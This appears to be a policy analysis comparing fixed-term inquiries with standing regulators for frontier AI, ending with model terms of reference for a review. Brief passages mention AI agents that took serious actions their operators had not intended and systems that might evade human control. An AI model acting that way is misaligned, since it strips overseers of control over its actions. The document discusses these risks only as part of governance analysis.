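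The Law Commission goes further and takes on a project only if the responsible department says it seriously intends to reform that area of law. This removes many proposals that would otherwise fail at acceptance, the second step in the four-step test. The approach can work well for new technology. The commission and its Scottish counterpart began a review of self-driving vehicles in 2018 and reported in January 2022, and Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act* in May 2024. But a body that needs a department's commitment before it starts is badly placed to examine a risk that ministers would rather not discuss.

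Permanent bodies can also keep pressing a recommendation, which an inquiry can't do once it has closed. The 9/11 Commission closed a month after publishing its report. In 2012 the NTSB asked the US truck and bus safety regulator to set up a continuing programme to monitor and improve how operators manage driver fatigue. The board was still pursuing this seven years later through its "Most Wanted List" of improvements, which it had maintained for three decades.

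A standing body's persistence doesn't guarantee results. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted a final report with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Six months after that, it complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps. It credited Congress with historic steps but noted that members had left for the summer without finishing the bill. Because the NTSB is permanent, it still had the staff and authority to object to the delay.

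### How a regulator turns a finding into an order

A regulator doesn't need a minister to accept its findings, because the legislature has already set a general standard and decided what the regulator may do when someone falls short of it. The regulator then has to show that a particular company or product has fallen short.

The FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It normally publishes a proposed directive, takes comments and issues a final version, but it can skip the consultation in an emergency. England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which registers and inspects hospitals, care homes and GP surgeries, follows a similar sequence. If its inspectors find a breach, it can propose a new condition on the provider's registration, consider the provider's objections and then impose the condition.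 The provider can appeal to a tribunal. If people may be at risk of harm, the CQC can impose the condition at once, and the provider can appeal afterwards.

Courts and tribunals therefore do much of the checking for a regulator that ministers do for an inquiry, often after the regulator's order has taken effect. This timing is a regulator's main advantage for someone worried about delay. But it depends on the legislature writing a usable standard, which is harder for frontier AI than for aircraft. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to mitigate them. A vague standard would encourage companies to challenge every order in court, while a precise one could be out of date within a year.

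### How regulators fail

The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX when one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later it ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. The following month its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

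A congressional investigation later criticised the FAA for letting Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. The agency did this partly because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than FAA staff did. An AI regulator would start with the same problem, probably more severely, because AI developers employ most of the experts and can pay far more than a public body.

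The UK House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned ministers to guard against regulatory capture, where an industry gains undue influence over the rules or the people who make them. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a "clear conflict of interest". The agency funds research and doesn't regulate anyone, but much the same people would be qualified to run an AI regulator.

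#### The Dash review

In May 2024 the UK government asked Penny Dash, a doctor and the chair of an NHS board in London, to review the CQC. She published interim findings in July and a full report in October. The CQC had carried out roughly 7,000 inspections and assessments in 2023–24, less than half the number before the pandemic. About a fifth of the services it could rate had never received a rating. A reorganisation had moved specialist inspectors into general teams, and some inspectors told the review they had never been inside a hospital before inspecting one.

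The CQC still had all its legal powers, including the power to impose conditions on a dangerous provider. But it could use that power only if it knew the provider was dangerous, and it had not inspected many providers for years. Dash measured the regulator's activity and organisation, so her figures can't show how many patients were harmed as a result. They do show that a regulator can keep all its powers and still stop producing the findings it needs to use them.

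The review also supports the case for short inquiries. Dash had no power to compel evidence and finished in five months. A general election replaced the government that had appointed her, yet the new health secretary, Wes Streeting, declared the CQC not fit for purpose on the day her interim findings came out. His decision was easier than that of most ministers who receive a critical report, because the failures had happened under his opponents, in a body at arm's length from his department.

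#### Money and political direction

Budget cuts can weaken a regulator without any change in the law. Government funding for the Environment Agency's environmental protection work in England fell by roughly two thirds during the 2010s. Over the same period, the agency relied largely on water companies to test their own discharges and report the results. Frontier AI developers also do most of their own safety testing, and a regulator that couldn't afford to repeat the tests would have to rely on the developers' results.

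Ministers can also change a regulator's priorities by changing its leaders. In January 2025 the UK government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. It appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as interim chair. The authority kept the powers it had just received over the largest technology companies, but those companies could reasonably expect it to use them more gently.

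### Whether permanent bodies last

People who favour a permanent body often assume that it will survive the next election. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that of 175 organisations inside the US federal government in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. On average, about one in 300 had disappeared each year.

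David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their founding, and found that 62% no longer existed by the end of that period. Part of the difference comes from the samples. Lewis's included agencies that lasted only a short time, while many of Kaufman's organisations were already old in 1923 and had survived the early years, when an agency has few allies and no settled role. The results also depend on whether a researcher counts a merger or a major reorganisation as the end of an agency.

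A new AI body would look much more like the agencies in Lewis's sample. He also found that agencies were more likely to be terminated when their creators' political opponents came to power, which is when a permanent body is supposed to be most useful.

Abolishing an agency doesn't necessarily end its rules. In July 2025 a temporary independent commission on the water industry in England and Wales, led by Jon Cunliffe, recommended abolishing Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator since 1989. The government agreed the same day, but it planned to regulate the industry more firmly by passing Ofwat's work to a new regulator with wider powers. An agency can also keep its staff but lose its purpose, and it would still count as a survivor in a tally like Kaufman's.

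### AI bodies in late 2026

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models and develop safety guidance. The institute worked through voluntary agreements with developers. It had no founding statute to protect its purpose, so the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change its role without a vote in Congress. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks, including those from foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

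The UK AI Security Institute has been luckier, surviving a change of party and another change of prime minister since Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, though it has been renamed. It describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that developers work with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. This has already limited its access to models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The science committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access.

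The institute's great strength is that it can keep measuring what frontier models can do. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, cited its finding that the length of cyber tasks these models could dependably finish had doubled about every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. An inquiry could have recorded their capabilities on one date, but its figure would have been badly out of date before most governments had replied to its report.

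The AI Security Institute can also get a minister's attention very quickly. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was. The institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and that afternoon Burnham read parts of it aloud to a committee of senior MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026). Few inquiries have had so fast a response. But Burnham was responding to a warning, which is easier than implementing a recommendation that a company or department opposes.

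The EU's AI Office is the clearest example of a standing regulator for frontier models. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the parts of the *AI Act* that cover general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. The office can then demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

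The European Commission can act on a finding about a general-purpose AI model without a national minister accepting it first. But its enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how well it will use them. The Commission's AI Office is also less independent than a court, because it answers to politically appointed commissioners who face pressure from member states and Washington.

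Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, said the institute would evaluate AI technology, recommend changes to the law and ensure that companies comply with existing laws. But it has no enforcement powers of its own and depends on existing regulators to act.

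| Body | Can it require access to a model? | Can it restrict or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No, access is voluntary | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as redirected in 2025 | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, through the European Commission |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | No | No |

### Acting without either an inquiry or a regulator

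The fastest known action against frontier models came from the US Commerce Department, which is not one of these bodies. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls, which let the government restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In the same month President Donald Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, argues that the government has nevertheless ended up with a licensing system in practice.

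A government may not need to choose between an inquiry and a regulator before it can act. The US Commerce Department already had a power broad enough to take a model off the market, and it acted without waiting for a report. Other governments may have less power to act, because the frontier AI companies and most of their computers are in the United States.

A quick decision to withdraw a model can still rest on a poor assessment of the risk, and the public can't judge that assessment without seeing the reasoning. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. A dedicated regulator would normally have to publish its standards and give companies reasons they could challenge. The use of executive powers of this kind also depends heavily on the president, who could stop using them against AI developers without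 Congress repealing anything.

### The case for a UK frontier AI regulator

In July 2024 the UK government promised to seek legislation that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later it had not produced a bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees published reports that pressed the government to act.

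The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026 after a 14-month inquiry. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. The committee's main argument is that UK law falls mostly on the organisations that use AI systems, although the companies that build them are better able to prevent harm. A council that buys a system can't easily find out how the developer trained it. Existing regulators also have no power to test a system before release or to block its release if the risks are unacceptable.

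The committee wants an AI Bill and a single independent regulator to set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish companies that break the rules. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The bill would ban some uses outright, along with very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. To keep up with the technology, the committee would put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes that are easier to change.

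That last idea is sensible, but the codes would have to settle most of the difficult questions. A ban on systems that can evade control needs a reliable test for whether a system can do so, and researchers don't yet have one. The committee's remit also shaped its answer. It spent much of its inquiry on problems such as facial recognition and biased profiling, and a single regulator for everything from recruitment software to frontier models could easily spend most of its time on the more common complaints.

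The second report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, deals with frontier AI more directly. The committee held its first evidence session on 13 October, with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published the report five weeks later, on 18 November. A permanent committee could move this fast because it already had members, staff and a meeting room. It also plans further reports, so this one didn't need to cover everything.

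The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the AI Security Institute but stresses that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents or get its way when its own safety assessment differs from the company's. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. Several of them are powers that a regulator would normally have:

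- a legal right of access to models
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- the power to restrict or halt deployment

Other measures would apply before any product reached the public, such as controls on how companies train and use models internally. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", which mainly concerns open-weight models that anyone can download and run. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but it can't recall copies of a model from thousands of private computers.

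The human rights committee asks for one independent body, whereas the business committee, in its summary, leaves decisions about acceptable risk with the government, answerable to Parliament. The business committee proposes a combination of targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Parliament could give the missing powers to a new regulator, an existing one or the institute itself.

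One serious objection to giving the institute enforcement powers is that company staff might become more guarded with its researchers. Developers share information with it partly because it can't punish them. Investigators such as the NTSB stay separate from regulators partly for this reason. The other serious objection is that most of the leading developers are beyond the UK's legal reach, as the business committee acknowledges. A UK regulator could make access to the British market conditional on testing, but a company could release a model elsewhere first, and the UK could do little about an open-weight model published in China.

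Neither objection justifies the government's older position that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", as Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament in September 2025 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). That makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because an employment regulator can examine how an employer uses it, but it works badly when the danger arises during training or testing, before there is a user. The AI Security Institute itself reported at least one of the incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents took serious actions that their operators hadn't intended.

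By 23 September 2026 the minister had softened his wording. In a letter to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This does not commit the government to any of them.

The government's formal reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. It had not appeared when campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. On the usual two-month timetable, the reply to the business committee isn't due until January 2027.

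Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him about AI. He proposed four international guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the same day: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report. For the independent checks, however, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help evaluating their models. He didn't announce a regulator or give the institute a legal right to see a model, so a company could still refuse access.

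## Writing the terms of reference for a frontier AI review

AI companies can refuse a fixed-term inquiry, just as they can the UK's institute. The inquiry's terms of reference largely determine how it can respond, and they also determine whether it examines frontier AI at all. The most useful current example is South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, the first Australian royal commission on the subject. It began on 1 October 2026 with three commissioners and a budget of up to A$3 million, and its final report is due by 1 July 2027. Most of its terms cover subjects other than frontier risk.

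### Policy advice or finding out what went wrong

A government has to decide whether it wants a policy inquiry, a forensic inquiry or a mixture, to use Ireton's terms. The Institute for Government found that British inquiries often start without a clear, shared understanding of their main purpose. It wants ministers to choose from a published set of options, depending on whether their aim is to change policy, learn lessons, help people reconcile or hold a long forensic investigation.

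The South Australian Government chose policy advice as the purpose of its AI inquiry. Its August announcement, *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*, described an inquiry that would propose solutions "rather than look retrospectively into issues from a judicial or legal perspective". It cited two earlier state commissions as models, one on early childhood education and the other the Royal Commission into Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence. The latter concentrated on existing policies, laws, administrative arrangements and funding. A state controls many of these directly, because it runs the police and pays for many of the support services. It has much less control over frontier AI, because the developers are overseas.

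Other Australian commissions have looked for fault. The federal inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded repayment of welfare debts many people did not owe, had to establish "who was responsible for it", according to the terms reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022) on the law blog barnoldlaw. By then the federal government had said it would cancel or repay more than 400,000 debts, so it was hard to deny that something had gone wrong. Victoria combined the two purposes in August 2026, when it gave a former chief justice a year to investigate its construction industry. Clyde & Co's *Terms of Reference released for Victorian Royal Commission into the Construction Sector* (2026) lists both the alleged corruption and the systems around it among the subjects of the investigation.

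Policy advice is probably quicker to produce, and company staff may speak more freely if nobody is deciding whether their employer broke the law. But general advice about future risks is easier to dismiss than a detailed account of a real incident, and Tama found that US commissions appointed without a crisis had much less influence. The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 would give an inquiry plenty to investigate.

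A frontier AI inquiry should therefore mostly give policy advice, and also carefully reconstruct two or three incidents. Its terms should say that it will not decide who is liable. The *Inquiries Act 2005* already bars British inquiries from ruling on civil or criminal liability, although they can report facts from which a court might infer it.

### What South Australia's terms cover

The South Australian terms are broad, judging by The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) and Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026).

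| Subject | What the commissioners must examine | Bearing on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | How AI could raise productivity and help local industry compete | Slight |
| Work | Effects on jobs and workplace practices, and how to soften them | Slight |
| Education | How the education system uses AI and should adapt to it | Slight |
| Public services | Opportunities and risks when the public service uses AI | Some, where agencies depend on frontier models |
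| Regulation | Rules to encourage safe and responsible development, deployment and use, and ways AI could simplify the state's own regulation | The most direct |
| Society | Social benefits, protection from risks, and effects on trust and democracy | Some |

The word "development" in the regulation item gives the strongest basis for asking the commission to take up frontier risk. It would allow the commissioners to ask how companies test a model before releasing it. But none of the reported items requires them to ask whether models can help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, whether people can keep control of AI agents, or who should be told about a serious incident. A commission with nine months and five other subjects could easily give all of this only a few pages.

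The terms also require the commissioners to consider practical actions in the short to medium term. This suits a school system, but in a frontier AI review it could discourage work on dangers that nobody has yet seen, even though some of them may arrive in the short term.

The premier's case for the inquiry dealt much more directly with frontier AI than its terms of reference do. According to Information Age's *South Australia announces AI royal commission*, when he announced the inquiry he described "a new form of intelligence" that would match and then exceed human abilities, and said the next two years would "change everything". He accepted that the commission might not produce specific policies for individual models, but hoped it would provide an "architecture" for a society in which AI works for people.

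The terms are defensible because a state can change what its schools teach and how its hospitals use AI, so recommendations on those subjects have someone to carry them out. It can do little about a model that a company trains in California. Syron reports in *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expects the federal government will have to regulate AI in the end. Walsh thinks the state inquiry could help to "kick start" that regulation, and he points to social media, where South Australia pushed for an under-16s ban before it became federal law.

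Before the government published the terms, Walsh also warned that such a wide subject and a fairly tight deadline would need "very carefully crafted" terms. The published terms leave most of that work to the commissioners, who will have to decide which subjects to cover in little depth. Their backgrounds will probably influence that decision.

Earlier Australian reviews put a similar emphasis on the use of AI. In its *Review of artificial intelligence use in Victoria*, the Victorian Government asks the state's Commissioner for Economic Growth to recommend changes that would support AI use. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for a Senate committee on adopting AI included risks and harms, but the examples were bias, discrimination and error. These are real problems, but an inquiry could spend all its time on them without examining the most capable models.

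#### Leaving out data centres

The commission will not examine AI infrastructure such as data centres. Malinauskas called them "simply an infrastructure play" and said that how society uses the technology matters much more, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). But the government's written announcement had listed AI infrastructure, including its energy and water use, among the subjects for the terms of reference.

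Excluding data centres makes some practical sense. The federal government plans its own AI legislation for 2027, largely about data centres and copyright, and national and state leaders were already discussing common standards. The narrower scope also gives the commission a better chance of finishing on time. But it removes the most contentious local question. Residents of Tailem Bend had complained that companies were proposing large data centres without consulting them, and the infrastructure company Firmus Technologies had bought land there and in Port Augusta. The government should expect people to suspect its motives for excluding a live dispute from an independent inquiry.

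Excluding data centres completely from a frontier AI review would be a mistake, because their operators can see who is using large amounts of computing power and have to stop thieves from copying the models stored there. The terms could leave out planning permission, water and electricity prices but keep model security and the monitoring of large training runs.

#### The charge of headline-seeking

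Ashton Hurn, the state's opposition leader, called the commission "a $3 million headline on the taxpayer dime" that risked repeating work parliament had already done. A parliamentary committee had made 15 recommendations, including that the state work with the federal government on national AI laws. Hurn wanted to know how many of the 15 the government had implemented.

The complaint about duplication is only partly convincing. The terms of reference in the Parliament of South Australia's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered subjects such as privacy, data security, bias and the state's chances of developing an AI industry, and submissions closed in August 2023. AI has changed so much since then that the committee's evidence about what models can do is of little use now. Hurn's question about implementation is much better. If the government can't show what it did with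 15 recommendations, it is hard to be confident that it will act on the next set. An inquiry could settle the matter with little effort by publishing an account of what happened to them in its first month.

Many useful inquiries began with a politician who wanted a headline. Malinauskas answered that the cost was "chicken feed" beside the cost of failing to think the problem through. InDaily also reported support from SA Unions, which cited a poll in which 53% of workers expected AI to worsen the job market within three to five years. The government avoided the common abuse of using an inquiry to delay action by promising that no state AI rules or policies would wait for the commission's report.

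### Choosing the commissioners

A single judge usually chairs a British inquiry. Judges know how to run hearings, treat witnesses fairly and write findings that survive a legal challenge. These skills matter most when an inquiry is likely to blame someone. A panel can cover more subjects, but its members may disagree and it takes longer to recruit. The Institute for Government notes that ministers have struggled to find even one chair for some British inquiries.

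South Australia's panel has some of both. The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who ran the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for more than a decade. He was also a senior official of the national trade union federation and now sits on the Reserve Bank's monetary policy board. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. Christopher Manning is a Stanford professor and one of the most cited researchers in the field that produced today's language models.

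This is a strong panel for an inquiry into work and economic policy, with enough technical knowledge to question what companies tell it. It is a less obvious choice for frontier risk, because the biographies from the South Australian Department of the Premier and Cabinet (2026) mention no career in national security or in testing models for dangerous abilities. A frontier review would need at least one member with each background, even if that meant giving up an economist.

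#### Links to the industry

Pounder "has worked with OpenAI", according to the same official biography, which does not give the dates or the role. Manning is a general partner at AIX Ventures, an investment firm, and a member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI. Recommendations about regulation could affect the value of both businesses.

None of this shows that either commissioner will be biased, and people who have never worked with an AI company are less likely to notice when its account of a safety test leaves something out. A commissioner can disclose a finished consulting job and let the public judge it, but a current investment whose value the report could affect is harder to excuse. The usual remedies are to sell it, hand control to someone else or stay out of the relevant decisions. For a frontier review, commissioners should have no current financial interest in a company that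 develops frontier models.

The state has its own link to OpenAI. Malinauskas signed a memorandum of understanding on skills, research and attracting investment with the company's president, Greg Brockman, during a trip to America that ended the day before he announced the commission. He also discussed his plan for the inquiry with major technology companies on the trip, but did not tell the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, about it before the announcement.

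There is a case for talking to the companies first, because Malinauskas wants every company he met to take part and South Australia may need their goodwill to get any evidence. But OpenAI is now a possible investor in the state, a likely witness and a company the recommendations could affect. The government could reduce the conflict between these roles by publishing the full memorandum and records of any meeting where ministers and AI companies discussed the inquiry. It should also have spoken to Canberra, because the recommendations that matter most for frontier AI would need federal laws.

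### Keeping ministers out of the drafting

A separate federal inquiry shows how ministers' offices can influence a report before anyone outside government sees it. On 13 October 2026 a parliamentary committee on AI sent the prime minister an open letter with more than six pages of early recommendations. Independent senator David Pocock said the prime minister's office had already checked and marked up a copy. The AAP news agency saw the mark-ups, in which a senior adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

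Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, and her Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted that the committee was working independently. Pocock also complained that the chair had no time to consider changes, so the mark-ups don't prove that the adviser altered anything. But readers can't tell which recommendations are the committee's own if a minister's staff have commented in private.

A royal commission is more independent than a committee chaired by a government MP, but its staff may still have good reason to test proposals with officials before publishing them. The commission can get officials' advice openly by publishing its draft proposals and inviting everyone, including ministers, to respond in writing. Security officials may need to see some passages privately, but the terms of reference can limit them to pointing out facts that would cause harm if published.

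### Powers and money

According to Law Handbook SA's *What is a royal commission?*, South Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1917* lets the state's commission compel evidence much as a federal commission can. But the government plans to rely more on public submissions, community forums, surveys and industry roundtables. That makes sense for a subject like education, where the main problem is hearing from enough people. A frontier review depends much more on documents that a few companies would rather keep private, so it should have the power to compel their disclosure, even if it hopes never to use it.

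Formal powers can make an inquiry slower and more expensive, because witnesses bring lawyers and the inquiry then needs its own. The Institute for Government cites an audit that found that legal staff were the largest cost of British inquiries, at around a third of spending. A chair can limit the delay and expense by asking for evidence first and issuing a formal notice only after a refusal.

The A$3 million budget is about what South Australia spent on its domestic violence commission. That may well be enough for a policy inquiry that mostly takes submissions, but it wouldn't pay for much technical work. Suppose an inquiry hired eight specialists at a full cost of A$250,000 a year each. Nine months of their time would cost A$1.5 million, half the budget, before the inquiry had paid its commissioners, lawyers or other staff.

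A short inquiry also has trouble recruiting, because few researchers will leave a secure job for nine months of work. If the evidence includes classified material, recruits may spend several of those months waiting for a security clearance. The inquiry would do better to borrow staff who already have the skills and the clearance, from the UK AI Security Institute or its Australian counterpart. Both are government bodies, so the inquiry should choose the staff and direct their work itself.

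### Evidence from companies abroad

A national inquiry can send a summons to a foreign company's local office or to an employee who lives in the country, but the office may truthfully reply that it sells subscriptions and holds no records of safety tests. A state inquiry, such as one in South Australia, would also have to rely on federal law about serving documents across state borders to summon an office in Sydney.

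Australia can already extend an inquiry's reach by combining federal and state authority. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion was set up after the attack at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, in which 15 people died. Its *Terms of reference* lists the federal letters patent and matching documents from the states, which give the commissioner, Virginia Bell, both kinds of authority. South Australia issued its letters patent on 22 January 2026, under the same 1917 Act that governs its AI commission (*South Australia Letters Patent*, 2026). A frontier AI inquiry could use the same arrangement, preferably led by the federal government.

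None of these documents has legal force in San Francisco. American courts can order a person in the United States to provide evidence for a "foreign or international tribunal", but in *ZF Automotive US v. Luxshare* (2022) the Supreme Court limited that phrase to governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate disputes. An inquiry that only makes recommendations would probably not qualify, even if it were set up partly to reconstruct an incident, because it makes no binding decisions.

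Foreign executives can also refuse to appear. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. In November the committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American software entrepreneur whose company was suing Facebook, was in London on business with internal Facebook documents from the lawsuit. Parliament's serjeant at arms made him hand them over, and the committee published many of them the following month. The committee got this valuable evidence because Kramer happened to be in London, and an inquiry can't plan for that kind of luck.

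An inquiry can get more dependable evidence at home. It can require government departments to produce their contracts with AI companies, the test results they received and the incidents they recorded. It can question local businesses that use frontier models and invite former employees to speak, though confidentiality agreements may discourage some of them. The government also has some influence as a customer, because it could refuse to buy models from any developer that wouldn't cooperate, if it was prepared to do without them.

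### Trade secrets and security material

Even a company that can be summoned may have a legal reason to withhold information. Under Australia's federal *Royal Commissions Act 1902*, no witness has to disclose a "secret process of manufacture". Parliament had factories in mind, but a developer could argue that its method for training a model is such a process, and it isn't clear what a court would decide. A government planning a federal inquiry would be wise to ask Parliament to settle this before the first hearing.

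Arguments about secrecy can use up an inquiry's whole term. The British inquiry into undercover policing began in July 2015 and held its first public hearing in November 2020. The Institute for Government attributes much of the delay to tension with the Metropolitan Police over what to disclose and how to hear witnesses. A delay a tenth as long would take up more than six months of a nine-month inquiry.

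Inquiries usually hear secret evidence in private. In 2014 the UK government replaced the inquest into the death of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer poisoned in London, with a statutory inquiry because an inquest couldn't consider secret intelligence. The inquiry's chair, Robert Owen, heard some evidence in closed sessions. His public report left out the secret evidence but gave his conclusions, including that President Vladimir Putin had probably approved the killing. Readers had to trust him about what the secret evidence contained, which is easier with a respected judge than with a panel that has ties to one of the parties.

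A frontier AI inquiry can avoid some of these disputes by asking for less information. It usually needs to know which tests the company ran, what the results were, who saw them and what the company did next. It rarely needs the details of how the company trained a model, or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers will want to keep some of the test information confidential too, but more often because it is embarrassing than because a competitor could copy it.

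### The access companies already give outsiders

In late 2026 two leading developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, similar access to its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described its agreements with METR and three other organisations.

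| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic can't veto its reports | The assessors, independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
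| Delay | None mentioned in the announced terms | The company can request one |

Evaluators under these agreements already understand the systems and have regular contact with the people who run them, which a short inquiry could hardly achieve for itself. For METR, the Anthropic terms look somewhat better than OpenAI's, because "narrow redactions" is a tighter limit than "confidential information", a phrase that could cover most of what happens inside a company. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI has brought in a wider range of organisations, so one group's blind spots matter less.

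Anthropic likens METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority with a legal right to inspect, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. The companies also chose the evaluators, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even with complete freedom to publish.

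An inquiry shouldn't rely only on the published reports, since redactions may remove the detail that matters most to a government, and delays could push a finding past the inquiry's reporting date. The inquiry should ask the companies to let evaluators tell it privately about anything left out of the public version, including redactions the evaluators disagreed with. A company that already trusts METR with the information would struggle to justify withholding it from a judge with a security clearance.

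The government should make the request before it appoints the commissioners. Ministers have the most influence at that stage, because any company that refuses will be named in the announcement.

### Model clauses for a frontier AI review

Small changes in wording can have large effects. The Infected Blood Inquiry's terms included the "nature, adequacy and timeliness of the response of government", and the chair, Brian Langstaff, relied on that phrase to keep the inquiry open after his final report and monitor what ministers did. The clauses below are for a national inquiry with power to compel evidence and would need adapting to local law. The reporting date would go in a separate clause.

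1. Purpose: The Commission will advise the Government on how to reduce serious risks from frontier AI. It will also establish the facts of up to three past incidents. It will not decide whether anyone is civilly or criminally liable.

2. Scope: The Commission will examine whether frontier AI models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, whether developers can detect and stop models that act against instructions, how developers test and protect models before release, and which powers the Government lacks.

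3. Exclusions: The Commission will not examine employment, education, copyright or the planning of data centres. It may examine data centres where they affect the security of models or the monitoring of large training runs.

4. Earlier work: Within one month, the Commission will publish an account of what the Government did with the recommendations of previous AI reviews. The Government will not delay any law or policy because the Commission has yet to report.

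5. Members: The Commission will have a chair with experience of running formal hearings and at least two other members. One member must have tested frontier AI models, and one must have worked in national security.

6. Interests: No commissioner may work for a frontier AI developer or hold a financial interest in one. Each commissioner will publish all paid work for AI companies in the past five years, with dates and a description. The Government will publish its own agreements with those companies.

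7. Powers: The Commission may require any person within the jurisdiction to give evidence, produce documents or provide access to an AI model for testing. The Government will ask state and territory governments to grant matching powers.

8. Companies abroad: Before the Commission opens, the Government will ask each frontier AI developer to undertake in writing to answer its questions, provide safety test results and incident records, and release outside evaluators from any duty of confidence towards the Commission. The Government will publish each developer's answer.

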